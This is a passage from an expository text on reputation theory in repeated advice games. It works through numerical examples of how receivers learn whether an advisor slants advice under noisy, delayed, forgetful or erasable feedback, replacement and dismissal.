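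The time needed to recognise an advisor could depend heavily on how often it slants its answers. An advisor might slant the first answer, the second with probability ½, the third with probability ⅓, and so on. It would never stop slanting, but it would slant only about ten of the first 10,000 answers. With the success rates in the table, its entire infinite record would provide about 2 nats of evidence on average, which moves even odds to only about 7 to 1.

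The disappearance theorem rules out such a schedule in equilibrium, but it puts no number on how slowly the reputation may fade.

### A limit on surprises

*Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) introduced relative entropy to the theory of reputation. Its method gives bounds that hold in every equilibrium, because it limits how much receivers can be surprised in total. Mailath and Samuelson set out the argument.

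Suppose that the advisor is honest in every round and has a starting reputation of 1 per cent. Receivers' forecast of the whole record is then a blend in which the honest type has a weight of 1 per cent, so they give any record at least one hundredth of the probability it has under constant honesty. The relative entropy between the true process and their forecast is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the record. By the chain rule, this relative entropy equals the sum of the expected errors in each round, so receivers' total expected error over the whole game has the same limit.

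A sceptical receiver, who thinks the advice no more than 50 per cent likely to be honest, expects it to prove right at most 60 per cent of the time. Honest advice actually proves right 90 per cent of the time, so the formula gives an error of at least 0.226 nats. A budget of 4.6 nats covers about 20 sceptical receivers on average. With perfect feedback, each one uses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the budget covers only six, as in the older counting argument. If honest advice proved right two-thirds of the time and slanted advice one-third, each would use as little as 0.057 nats, and the budget could cover about 80.

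The budget also implies a minimum payoff for the strategic type. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting reputation of 1 per cent, this minimum is about 1.59 per round, compared with 1.88 under perfect feedback. At a discount factor of 0.999, it is about 1.96. Dalkıran and Yüksel note that Gossner's bounds coincide with those of Fudenberg and Levine as the discount factor approaches 1.

The argument is more useful for recognising a strategic advisor if it assumes that the advisor is in fact strategic. If the advisor's starting reputation is one half, receivers' total forecasting error over the game is at most ln 2. Mailath and Samuelson use this to derive the bound in the shorter proof of the disappearance theorem. It limits the number of rounds in which, for example, the advisor's reputation is at least one half and receivers expect at least three percentage points fewer right answers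 than honest advice would bring. With the success rates in the table, the limit is about 1,500 such rounds on average. An advisor with a reputation of exactly one half reaches this threshold if receivers expect the strategic type to slant its advice 10 per cent of the time.

The limit is loose, since an advisor who slants at a constant rate of 10 per cent reaches odds of 99 to 1 in about 270 rounds. But the limit holds in every equilibrium, whatever the pattern of slanting and however patient the advisor is. An advisor can keep a good reputation for longer only through rounds in which receivers expect almost perfect honesty.

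Receivers can also learn about an advisor's type from sources other than its advice, such as a remark by a former colleague. A hint that points to the right type 60 per cent of the time carries 0.08 nats of information, about as much as five checked answers from the 10 per cent slanter. Mailath and Samuelson show that a reputation can still be valuable to a patient advisor when receivers get a steady supply of hints, in a game where receivers see every slant. With one hint of this quality in each round, a patient strategic type is still guaranteed about 1.77 out of 2, because every honest answer that receivers did not expect raises its reputation sharply. The guarantee becomes useless when the hints are much more accurate.

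### One date for every equilibrium

Gossner's method doesn't count the rounds in which receivers expect near-perfect honesty. Cripps and colleagues' paper on private reputations shows that for any tolerance, such as 10 per cent, there is a date T such that in every equilibrium, a strategic advisor's reputation has a more than 90 per cent chance of staying below 10 per cent at all times after T. This doesn't follow from the reputation fading in each equilibrium, because a game may have infinitely many equilibria, and for any date, some equilibrium might preserve it for longer.

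The proof starts by supposing that there is no such date. Then for every date there is an equilibrium in which a strategic advisor has at least a 10 per cent chance of having a reputation of 10 per cent or more at some later time. Choosing one such equilibrium for each date gives a sequence of equilibria.

A strategy is a list of probabilities, one for every record that could arise. Because each probability lies between 0 and 1, the set of these lists is *compact*, meaning that any infinite sequence of them contains a subsequence that converges, entry by entry, to a limiting list. Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant to present choices, so the limit of these equilibria is itself an equilibrium.

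The disappearance theorem applies to the limiting equilibrium, so by some date a strategic advisor's average reputation there is below a sixth of 1 per cent. Equilibria far enough along the sequence are almost the same as the limit up to that date, so their average is below a third of 1 per cent. But in each of them the reputation also has at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching 10 per cent between that date and some later one. If we freeze the reputation when it reaches 10 per cent, the average at the later date must be at least 0.05 × 0.10, or half of 1 per cent. The average would then have risen from below a third of 1 per cent to at least half of 1 per cent, which is impossible because feedback tends to move beliefs towards the truth, so a strategic advisor's average reputation never rises.

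This argument proves that T exists but gives no way to calculate it. T may depend on the payoffs, the discount factor, the starting reputation and the quality of the feedback, and the theorem allows it to be longer than any real advisor's career.

### Honest error or slant

The calculations so far assume that receivers know how often an honest advisor is right, but honest advisors differ in ability. An honest advisor who is right 84 per cent of the time gives right and wrong answers at the same rates as one whose honest advice is right 90 per cent of the time but who slants one answer in ten. The relative entropy between their records is zero, so no number of checked answers can distinguish them.

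A receiver whose payoff depends only on whether the advice proves right, as in the game of Cripps and colleagues, may not care for now which advisor he has, because he earns 2.7 per question from either. The difference matters if a question comes up on which an advisor gains more than usual by slanting. The honest advisor will still be right 84 per cent of the time, but the other may be certain to slant.

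The two advisors differ in the direction of their mistakes. A broker who earns a commission whenever the client buys gains from some mistakes, such as recommending a bad purchase, but not from others, such as advising against a good one. If honest mistakes are split equally between the two kinds, the less able honest broker makes 8 of each in a hundred answers. The slanting broker makes 9 honest mistakes, 4.5 of each kind, and 7 more that all favour the broker, for a total of 11.5 that favour the broker and 4.5 that don't.

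If receivers record the direction of each mistake as well as the number, they gain about 0.016 nats per checked answer, so they need about 290 answers to move from even odds to 99 to 1. That is almost as fast as recognising the same slanting broker when they know how accurate an honest one is. The broker could even out the directions of its mistakes by deliberately advising against good purchases, but it would lose commissions and its overall success rate would fall to 77 per cent.

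This all assumes that honest mistakes are balanced, and they may not be. A surgeon who has spent a career seeing what operations can achieve may sincerely recommend too many of them. If 11.5 of an honest advisor's 16 mistakes in a hundred favour the advisor anyway, the two records are identical again, and receivers can't tell the advisors apart however many results they check. They would then need other evidence, such as what the advisor knew at the time or how the advice changes when the commission does.

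### When receivers do not know what the feedback means

Uncertainty about ability is one case of a more general problem, in which receivers don't know how conduct translates into results. In *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, Deb and Ishii (2025) study a long-lived player who knows this relationship and a series of short-lived players who don't. Their motivating example is a firm whose customers see an eco-label on its products but can't tell whether it is a strict certificate or a fake.

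Their main example carries over to advice. Suppose an advisor's questions are either all hard or all easy, and only the advisor knows which. Honest advice on hard questions proves right exactly as often as slanted advice on easy ones. Receivers do better to rely on their own judgement when the questions are easy, so they follow the advice only if they are at least two-thirds sure the questions are hard and the advice is honest.

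Suppose the advisor has a 10 per cent chance of being the honest type at the start, and hard and easy questions are equally likely. There is then a 5 per cent chance of an honest advisor with hard questions, and a 45 per cent chance of a strategic advisor with easy questions. If receivers expect the strategic type always to slant, these two cases produce the same results with the same frequencies, so their odds stay at 1 to 9 whatever happens. Receivers can therefore never be more than 10 per cent sure that they are getting honest advice on hard questions, and they never follow the advice. A strategic advisor with hard questions gains nothing from honesty, because a record of honest answers only makes receivers surer that it is slanting on easy questions. So it always slants, as receivers expect. Deb and Ishii show that this is an equilibrium at every discount factor, and that the long-lived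 advisor earns nothing in it, despite the chance that it is honest.

The payoff guarantee fails here even though receivers' forecasts are excellent. Gossner's argument still applies, and receivers learn to predict how often the advice will prove right, but they can't tell from that frequency how the advisor is behaving.

Deb and Ishii's remedy is a different committed type, one that sometimes acts in a way that reveals the situation and otherwise takes the action with the highest payoff once receivers believe it. If receivers think such a type is possible, and under some further conditions, a patient strategic player can imitate it and earn at least its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The committed type must keep returning to the revealing actions forever, though less and less often. Revealing the situation once at the start isn't generally enough, because noisy feedback never makes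 receivers completely certain and their doubts can return. Whether receivers would believe in such an advisor is an open question, since an advisor who never lies and also lowers its own payoff to give scheduled demonstrations is a less familiar idea than one who simply never lies.

The remedy also requires that, for each possible situation and each alternative to it, there is some way of acting whose results nobody could reproduce in the alternative. This is why the honest advisor that is right 84 per cent of the time has a harder problem than a more able one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that slanted advice from either is right 30 per cent of the time. The more able advisor can then produce any long-run frequency of correct advice from 30 to 90 per cent, and the less able one any from 30 to 84. The more able advisor can prove its ability by being right 90 per cent of the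 time, but the less able one can't prove that it is doing its best, because the more able one could produce the same record.

Deb and Ishii's receivers are unsure how feedback works, but they don't rule out the truth. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) uses the same two-by-two game as Cripps and colleagues to study receivers who do rule it out. They understand how the strategic type's conduct produces results, but they are wrongly certain that the honest type would do slightly better than anyone really can. If honest advice is right 90 per cent of the time, they might expect the honest type to be right 91 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent record then fits a strategic type that is almost always honest better than it fits the honest type. Vong proves that, however small the mistake, a sufficiently patient strategic advisor can earn essentially no more than if everyone knew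 its type. With the success rates in the table, that is 1.83 instead of 2.

The order of the steps in that proof matters. Vong fixes the mistake first, makes the advisor more and more patient, and only then shrinks the mistake. When the truth is 90 per cent and receivers expect 91 from the honest type, each checked answer provides about 0.0006 nats of evidence in favour of an always-honest strategic type, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 7,800 answers. If the mistake is a tenth of a percentage point, it takes more than 800,000. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.99, who cares little about anything after the first few hundred questions, would probably lose very little.

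Underestimating an honest advisor has the opposite effect. Vong also proves that the payoff guarantee survives if the strategic type can behave as receivers expect the honest type to. If they expect 89 per cent accuracy from an honest advisor who could achieve 90, a strategic advisor can slant one answer in sixty and produce exactly the record they expect.

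## Conditions under which reputations last

The disappearance theorem relies on the general fact that someone who keeps receiving informative evidence about a fixed characteristic will eventually learn it. Mailath and Samuelson sort the models of lasting reputation by which condition for this learning they drop. The advisor's type may change, or receivers may see only part of the record or misread what they see. In each case a strategic advisor can profit from a false reputation indefinitely.

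### Advisors who may have been replaced

Suppose that after each round there is a 1 per cent chance that a new advisor takes over without receivers noticing. A bank may pass a client's account to another broker, for instance, or a company may put a new version of an AI model behind the same name. Suppose also that 10 per cent of newcomers are the honest type. Receivers now revise their belief twice in each round, once for the feedback and once for the possible replacement:

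next reputation = 0.99 × (reputation after the feedback) + 0.01 × 0.10

With the same success rates as before, 90 and 30 per cent, and a strategic type that always slants, a bad result lowers a reputation of 90 per cent to 56.3, and the chance of replacement lowers it to 55.8. A good result raises it to 96.4, and the chance of replacement brings it back to 95.6. These corrections are small, but they limit how far a reputation can move. If receivers find proof of a slant, Bayes' rule takes the reputation to 0, but it starts the next round at 0.1 per cent. If they become certain that the advisor is honest, it starts the next round at 99.1 per cent, so the reputation at the start of a round can never leave that range.

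Replacement can help reputations last, even though it makes old evidence count for less. Mailath and Samuelson point out that an advisor whom receivers suspect of having changed must keep showing that he hasn't. They compare this to a bad meal at a favourite restaurant, after which a customer may well think that something has changed. This works only if receivers can't see the replacement happen, because otherwise they would start afresh with each new advisor.

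Replacement also undermines the threat that kept advisors honest under perfect feedback, which was to ignore forever anyone who had slanted their advice. If receivers ignore an exposed advisor and expect him to keep slanting, a single honest answer will lead them to conclude that an honest newcomer has replaced him, and they will follow the next piece of advice. A strategic advisor could therefore win back his audience with one honest answer and immediately slant again.

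Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium, adapted from Phelan (2006), that replaces this threat. Receivers see every slant. While the advisor's reputation is below one half, the strategic type is honest just often enough to make the overall chance of honest advice 50 per cent, so each honest answer roughly doubles the reputation. With the replacement figures above, an advisor who has just slanted starts at 0.1 per cent and rises to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 94 per cent with successive honest answers. Above one half, the strategic type always slants, and its reputation falls back to 0.1 per cent.

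Strategic advisors become more likely to slant their advice as their reputation rises, and only about one attempt in 11,000 lasts through all nine answers. Receivers who follow an advisor with a reputation of 94 per cent are therefore seldom wrong. At a discount factor of 0.9, receivers follow advice 44 per cent of the time just after a slant and always at other reputations. The strategic type earns an average of 1.88 from the moment after a slant and 2 from any other point. It would also earn 2 if it could commit to honesty.

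If types change too quickly, however, receivers can learn too little about the present from past conduct. Wiseman (2006), in *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, studied a firm that operates in many markets and tries to deter competitors. The firm switches at random between being "tough", meaning that it always fights entrants, and being "weak". It can sustain a reputation for toughness only if its type is persistent enough. Even then, periods in which competitors enter alternate with periods in which they stay away. Wiseman takes this to mean that a reputation "must be renewed occasionally".

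The strategic type in these models imitates a better type. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) reverses this: competent firms work hard to avoid being mistaken for "inept" firms, which can make only a low effort. Suppose an inept advisor is right 30 per cent of the time, a competent one who makes an effort is right 90 per cent of the time, and receivers pay according to the chance that the advice is right. If advisors are never replaced, a long good record convinces receivers that the advisor is competent. A wrong answer then hardly lowers the price, so the advisor has no reason to keep making an effort. If there is a 1 per cent chance of replacement after each answer and half of newcomers are competent, even an endless run of right answers leaves the probability of competence at about 99.3 per cent. One wrong answer lowers it to 94.5 per cent and the next price by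 about 3 per cent, which is enough to motivate effort only if the effort is a small burden.

In this model, entrants also compete to buy a departing firm's reputation. A competent entrant is most likely to buy an average reputation, which it hopes to improve. Inept entrants do better by buying a high reputation and depleting it, or by buying a low one. A client who consults an old practice with an excellent reputation therefore has some reason to ask whether it has recently changed owners.

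### What a renewable reputation is worth

These examples describe particular equilibria. *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) gives a lower bound on the strategic type's payoff that holds in every equilibrium, both at the start and after any record that can arise.

The bound uses the limit on how much an honest advisor can surprise receivers, with two changes. Let λ be the chance that the advisor stays from one round to the next, and μ the share of honest types among newcomers. However bad the record, there is at least a probability (1 − λ)μ that an honest newcomer has just taken over. Receivers' total forecasting error from then on, if the advisor is always honest, would therefore be at most the logarithm of 1 ÷ ((1 − λ)μ). But receivers also allow for the honest newcomer being replaced in turn, which adds up to ln(1 ÷ λ) in every later round.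 Averaged with the advisor's own weights on the future, the error per round is at most

(1 − δ) × ln(1 ÷ ((1 − λ)μ)) + ln(1 ÷ λ)

Each sceptical receiver still uses up at least 0.226 nats, so the formula gives these guarantees if 10 per cent of newcomers are honest:

| Discount factor | Chance of replacement per round | Guaranteed payoff after the worst record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.18 |
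| 0.999 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.90 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.99 |

Without replacement, the guarantee would eventually be worthless at all three discount factors.

The guarantee approaches 2 as the advisor becomes more patient and replacement becomes rarer, provided that replacement doesn't become rare too fast. Formally, (1 − δ) × ln(1 − λ) must go to zero, which is a weak condition because of the logarithm. At a discount factor of 0.999, the chance of replacement would have to fall to 1 in 10⁴³ to reduce the guarantee to 1.10, little more than the 1 an advisor earns when nobody listens. Impatience lowers the guarantee much more, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it is zero at every rate of replacement. Ekmekci and colleagues add that the condition holds if the game is played very frequently. An advisor who moves from weekly to daily questions is less likely to be replaced between one question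 and the next, and discounts the next one less.

The bound applies only to the advisor's earnings. A strategic type could earn 2 by being honest and trusted, or by alternating between exploiting receivers and regaining their trust.

### Records that forget

Receivers can also remain unsure of an advisor's fixed type if they can no longer see old answers. Mailath and Samuelson present a simple case of a model by Liu, in which each receiver sees only whether the advisor's previous answer was slanted. After an honest answer, receivers follow the advice, and the strategic type slants. After a slanted answer, the strategic type is honest half of the time, and receivers follow 44 per cent of the time if the discount factor is 0.9. That rate makes the strategic type indifferent between slanting again and answering honestly to restore its reputation.

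Over the long run, the strategic advisor is honest in one round out of three. If 60 per cent of advisors are the honest type, a receiver who sees only the previous answer, and sees that it was honest, can be about 82 per cent sure that the advisor is the honest type. Later receivers are no better informed, even after thousands of rounds. If they could see the full record, the first slanted answer would show them that the advisor was strategic.

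In a related model by Liu and Skrzypacz, receivers see the last K answers. The strategic type slants its advice as soon as all K are honest, then mixes honest and slanted advice until the last K are honest again. Until then, the record contains a slanted answer, so receivers know they face the strategic type. They still come to follow its advice more often, because they expect it to be honest often enough while it rebuilds its record. If K is large enough, a patient strategic type earns close to its commitment payoff after every record.

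Reputations can fail to help when receivers remember too much or too little. If receivers remember only one answer, rebuilding a reputation is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above one half. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a doctoral dissertation, examines a game between a car mechanic and his customers in which reputation harms everyone if customers know the full history. In this game, a patient mechanic behaves the same way when customers see a large but fixed number of recent jobs. When memory fades too fast, he does whatever benefits him most at the time.

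Reputations can last if a rating agency limits what receivers know about the advisor's past. In Ekmekci's *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (2011), only the agency sees the noisy feedback. It publishes one of a finite number of ratings, and receivers see only the latest. They follow the advice when the rating is high and ignore it while the rating is low. The strategic type is honest whenever its rating is high because it wants to avoid a low one. Low ratings are rare, so receivers get honest advice nearly all the time and do better than in the one-answer model. A patient strategic type earns close to 2 after every history, whereas an advisor known to be strategic could earn no more than 1.83 under the same feedback, even with the agency's help. However, these results hold in one equilibrium, and the same ratings may support worse ones.

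Forgetting therefore has a drawback. The strategic type stays honest because it always has a reputation to lose or rebuild, which is true only because receivers can't put enough evidence together to identify it. Under Ekmekci's ratings, a receiver with a highly rated advisor can't tell an honest type from a strategic one that is currently behaving well. This matters little unless the stakes are unusually high.

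Letting receivers see more can also hurt a patient advisor. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), Pei lets each receiver see the advisor's last few answers and the choices of earlier receivers. A patient advisor does well if receivers know every past answer, or if, as in Liu and Skrzypacz's model, they see only recent answers and not each other's choices. But when they see both recent answers and each other's choices, there are equilibria in which the advisor earns little from being honest. Receivers worry that the strategic type will slant its answers while its record is clean and be honest only once its record is spoilt, so they trust a clean record less.

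Even receivers with a full record can stay in doubt if they misread it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which receivers assume every advisor, including the strategic type, is honest at some constant rate. They are right about how often the strategic type is honest on average, but wrong about when. A patient strategic advisor first gives enough honest answers to win trust, and then slants its advice whenever it can without losing its audience. In the advice game it earns close to 2.5, the payoff from being honest just over half the time, and receivers never work out its type.

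### Records that the advisor can erase

A limited record loses good and bad answers alike as they age. An advisor who can choose which answers to remove will remove the bad ones, which changes the result. Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a firm that can erase any of its past actions at a low cost, for example by paying an unhappy customer to delete a review. The honest type of firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. Customers see the remaining record, but not how much was erased or how old the firm is.

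The advice game in the table, with suitable numbers, is Pei's main example. He proves that if the advisor has a long enough expected life, then in every equilibrium the strategic type earns close to 1, which is what it would earn with no reputation. This holds even if the great majority of advisors are honest, and even though the strategic type has an incentive to build a reputation and earns more than 2 per round once it has a long enough clean record.

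The reason is that building the reputation takes too long. Suppose erasing a slanted answer costs 0.2. An advisor who slants an answer and then erases it earns 0.8 more than by being honest, and its record stays the same. It will be honest only if a longer record raises its later earnings by enough to offset this gain. At a discount factor of 0.99, each extra honest answer must raise its average payoff by at least 0.008. The average payoff lies between 1 and 2.8, and 2.8 is what a fully trusted advisor earns by slanting and erasing every time. This range allows only about 220 such increases, so a strategic advisor must be able to win full trust within about 220 honest answers.

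Receivers, however, distrust short records. Suppose that 90 per cent of advisors are honest and that an advisor lasts 100,000 rounds on average. An honest advisor has fewer than 220 answers on its record only 0.2 per cent of the time. If all the strategic advisors erased their slants to keep their records short and clean, about 98 per cent of advisors with such records would be strategic, and receivers would ignore any advisor with a short clean record.

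Receivers can trust advisors with short clean records only if many strategic advisors give up, slanting their advice openly and leaving the slant on the record. Giving up earns a payoff of 1 from then on. An advisor gives up only if carrying on is worth no more than that, so in equilibrium strategic advisors expect about 1 either way. The longer advisors live, the rarer honest newcomers are, and the more suspicious a short record looks. Receivers probably lose much less than advisors do, since honest advisors spend almost their whole lives with long clean records that receivers trust.

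Pei proves that it doesn't help, in general, for honest advisors to show less of their record so that a short one no longer looks suspicious. If they commit to disclosing only half of their answers, for instance, a long-lived strategic type still earns no more than it would if nobody disclosed anything. If fewer than half of advisors are honest, receivers with no information ignore all advisors, and the strategic type earns about 1. If more than half are honest, receivers follow everyone, and the strategic type can slant in every round. Hiding records raises its payoff only if receivers would trust an advisor with no record.

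Pei cites a study by Nosko and Tadelis as suggestive evidence that sellers erase bad records. In that study, 99.3 per cent of reviews on eBay were positive although many buyers were dissatisfied. Unhappy buyers who never wrote a review would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show how often sellers erase their records.

### Receivers who can dismiss the advisor

In all these models, receivers must deal with whichever advisor they have, but *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) lets them choose. In its example of an election, each voter sees the incumbent's noisy record and either keeps him or picks a new politician from the pool. Some politicians always work hard, and the rest would rather not but want to stay in office. An advisor whom clients can dismiss is in much the same position. Kartik and colleagues assume that each new incumbent starts on the same terms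 as the last, and that no result proves that an incumbent shirked.

Suppose the advisor earns 1 per round in the post, and honesty reduces the strategic type's payoff by some fraction of that. Dismissal is the harshest penalty receivers can impose, so dismissing the advisor after every wrong answer gives it the strongest incentive to be honest. Suppose also that honest advice succeeds 90 per cent of the time, dishonest advice succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. This rule then keeps the strategic type honest in every round if honesty reduces its payoff by less than about 0.74. Above that, no dismissal rule can keep it honest in every round.

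If strategic advisors give up little enough by being honest, there is an equilibrium in which receivers always get honest advice from either type. But there are also equilibria in which strategic advisors keep returning to the post and slanting their advice, however long the game goes on. In these, receivers sometimes dismiss an advisor even though his record makes him more likely than a newcomer to be the honest type. They expect a strategic advisor with that record to slant much more than a strategic newcomer would, and given that expectation, they are right to dismiss him.

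When the threat of dismissal is too weak to keep strategic advisors honest, receivers can be more certain of a good outcome in the long run. Kartik and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, receivers eventually dismiss each strategic advisor they try and settle permanently on an honest one. A strategic advisor who keeps slanting advice will in time have a record so bad that even an unpromising newcomer looks better, while every honest advisor has some chance of building a record good enough never to be dismissed. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. If honest advisors are scarce, a new advisor almost certainly slants advice, so receivers may get bad advice from a long series of advisors before they find one to keep.

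## Feedback that comes late or only when advice is followed

In nearly all the models so far, receivers learn the result of each piece of advice before the next question, whether or not anyone acted on it. Advice about pensions, operations or start-ups rarely works like that. Late results weaken the advisor's reasons to be honest, and if results appear only when receivers follow the advice, receivers can stop learning altogether.

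### What a delay costs

A strategic advisor weighs what a slant earns now against what it may cost later. It stays honest only if

gain from the slant ≤ added chance of a bad result × δ^L × loss of reputation

Here L is the number of rounds between the advice and its result. The loss of reputation is the fall in the value of the advisor's later earnings after a bad result, measured at the time the result comes out. With the usual success rates of 90 and 30 per cent, a slant adds 0.6 to the chance of a bad result, and it gains the advisor 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the condition gives these figures:

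| Rounds until the result | Weight of the loss | Loss needed to deter one slant | Gain from slanting every answer in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 4.6 | 63 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 254 | 99 |

A delay of ten rounds hardly matters, but with a delay of 500 no punishment is harsh enough to deter slanted advice. The worst that receivers can do is ignore the advisor for ever, which cuts its earnings from 2 to 1 in every later round. At this discount factor that loss is worth 100 when it begins, but discounting over the delay makes it too small to deter a slant whose result takes more than 407 rounds to appear. At a discount factor of 0.9 the limit is 17 rounds. Real limits are lower, because one bad result barely lowers a well-regarded advisor's reputation. In the earlier example, the advisor's reputation fell only from 90 to 85 per cent,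 and receivers still listened to it.

The condition covers only a single slant, but delay also encourages further slants. Suppose that feedback is perfect, and receivers ignore an advisor for ever once a slant comes to light. An advisor who has slanted once knows that it will be exposed whatever it does next, so it will slant every answer until then. It gains one unit in each of the L rounds before exposure and loses one unit in each round after it. Honesty is therefore the better plan only if δ^L is at least one half, which means a delay of at most 68 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99 and at most six at 0.9.

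While results are delayed, receivers act on advice that nobody has checked. With a delay of 100 rounds, 100 answers are always awaiting results. With prompt feedback, an advisor who slants every answer reaches odds of 99 to 1 of being strategic after about five checked answers. With the delay, that advisor has given about 105 slanted answers by the time those five results arrive. An advisor who slants a tenth of its answers takes about 270 checked answers to recognise, and the same delay raises its total from about 27 slanted answers to 37. A delay therefore helps most the advisors who would be caught fastest with prompt feedback.

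When advice has a long horizon, it often matters whether the advisor will still be there. Suppose the result of pension advice comes out in thirty years. An advisor who discounts money at 3 per cent a year still counts the eventual loss at 41 per cent of its full value, and a loss of about four times the gain from slanting the advice would deter the slant. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that the advisor leaves the job and escapes the consequences, the 41 per cent falls to 1.7 per cent, and the loss must be about 95 times the gain to deter the slant.

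### When holding results back helps

Getting results sooner can make cooperation harder when feedback is noisy, so receivers should not always want them as soon as possible. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a long partnership: a lower interest rate, a shorter period in which each partner's action stays fixed, and a shorter lag before accumulated information is reported. Under perfect feedback, the three are equivalent. Under imperfect feedback, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

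Their partners have no hidden types, so the closest case in the advice game is an advisor known to be strategic. When every result is revealed immediately, a bad result must lower this advisor's payoff by at least 1.67. Bad results that follow honest advice then lower its payoff by about 0.17 per round, which leaves the familiar ceiling of 1.83.

Now suppose that results come out in pairs, and receivers punish the advisor only if both are bad. This happens to an honest advisor 1 per cent of the time. If the advisor slants one of the two answers, the chance rises to 7 per cent. Because the difference is only 6 points, the penalty must be much larger, about 17 units at a discount factor of 0.99, or roughly twenty rounds without an audience. But an honest advisor suffers it only once in a hundred pairs. Its expected loss is again about 0.17, now per pair instead of per round, and it earns about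 1.92.

A bad pair is no stronger evidence of slanting than a single bad result, since a slant makes either one seven times as likely. The advisor earns more because one expected loss now covers two rounds. Longer batches would reduce the waste further, but the penalty needed grows tenfold with each extra answer. At this discount factor, batches of three would need a penalty of about 170, and receivers can inflict less than 100.

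The scheme also requires that the advisor not see the results before the batch is complete. An advisor who learns that the first answer proved right knows no punishment can follow, and will slant the second. A consultant whose client evaluates projects once a year may not learn the results until then. A broker can watch the share price, so publishing his results in batches would delay the evidence without improving his incentives.

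### Advice to do nothing

Other results never arrive because nobody takes the action that would produce them. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of an analyst who advises an investor not to fund a start-up. If the start-up stays unfunded, the investor never learns whether it would have been profitable. Similarly, a referee who recommends rejecting a paper helps to keep it obscure, and nobody questions the recommendation.

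In their model, the expert may be good or bad at judging, and neither she nor her audience knows which. She wants the audience to think she is good at it. What people learn afterwards depends on what they believe after hearing her, because more of them act when they expect the project to succeed, and their experience then reveals how good it was.

A numerical example shows how this distorts the advice. Suppose that good experts judge correctly 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 60 per cent, and that the expert is equally likely to be either. Four start-ups in ten are worth funding. Investors will fund one if they think it has at least a 20 per cent chance of being worthwhile, and once they do, everybody learns whether it was.

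After studying a start-up, the expert thinks it is 67 per cent likely to be worth funding, allowing for her own possible error. If she recommends it and proves right, the probability that she is a good judge rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If she proves wrong, it falls to 20. She expects it to be 47 per cent on average, because start-ups are usually unpromising and a favourable verdict is slightly more likely to come from a poor judge. If she advises against it instead, an audience that believes her puts the start-up's chances at 18 per cent and doesn't fund it. No one then learns whether she was right, and her reputation rises to 53 per cent because she agreed with the general pessimism. She therefore advises against a start-up that she thinks is probably worth funding.

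An audience that understands this can't fully trust her rejections, so they convey less information. Camara and Dupuis conclude that experts who care about their reputation favour established firms and reinforce pessimism about newcomers. They expect consumer reviews and competition among experts to reduce the distortion, since both give the audience other ways to learn the truth.

They also find that a better reputation can make an expert less credible, which they call the "Guru Effect". In the same example, suppose that the expert has only a 20 per cent chance of being good. Her rejection now lowers investors' estimate of the start-up's chances only as far as 26 per cent, so they fund it anyway. Since her advice will be tested whatever she says, she does best to report what she believes. A more respected expert can prevent the test by rejecting the start-up, which gives her a reason to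 do so against her own judgement.

A similar caution appears even if the expert's rejections don't affect her standing at all. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert chooses between recommending a safe option, which leaves her reputation unchanged, and a risky one, which raises or lowers it. She recommends the risky option only if her confidence in it is at least

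loss from a failure ÷ (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

An advisor who would lose 15 points of reputation if a risky option failed and gain 5 if it succeeded must be at least 75 per cent confident in it before proposing it. If failures become relatively more damaging as reputation grows, experts with high reputations need more confidence. The model therefore predicts that senior advisors propose risky options less often than juniors and succeed more often when they do.

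Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) show in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* that the cheapest way for an organisation to offset this bias is to pay the adviser when a recommended project fails. Suppose that advisers recommend projects when they are at least 50 per cent confident of success, and that their average confidence in the projects they recommend is 65 per cent. To give the least confident adviser one extra unit of expected pay, the organisation could pay a bonus of 2 after every success, which costs 1.3 per recommendation on average. Paying 2 after every failure gives her the same incentive but costs only 0.7, because less of the money goes to advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway. In practice, the payment could be a promise not to dismiss the adviser if the project fails.

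These three models concern ability, but dishonest advisors can also avoid detection by advising against action when that suits their interests. A surgeon who earns a fee per operation produces evidence about her advice whenever a patient agrees to one, whereas a doctor whom an insurer pays to keep costs down produces none when a patient follows his advice to go without treatment. Receivers will therefore learn of the surgeon's slant much sooner, even if both slant their advice equally often. The identification condition fails in the doctor's case unless patients get a second opinion or somebody tracks the untreated ones.

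### When receivers walk away

Feedback also stops when receivers lose trust in an advisor. Suppose advice gives a result only if the receiver follows it, and the strategic type always slants. An advisor starts with a reputation of 60 per cent, and receivers follow the advice as long as the reputation is above 50 per cent. One bad result lowers it to 18 per cent. The next receiver ignores the advice, so there is no new result, and every later receiver sees the same record and makes the same choice.

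If the advisor is strategic, little is lost, because nobody follows it even though its reputation stays at 18 per cent instead of fading to zero. Honest advisors do worse, since even after a good first answer, one bad result is enough to lose their audience. With these numbers, about a fifth of them lose it for good. If results came out whether or not receivers followed the advice, receivers would eventually recognise every one of these advisors as honest. No single receiver has a reason to try a distrusted advisor, because he would bear any loss himself while the information would benefit those who come later.

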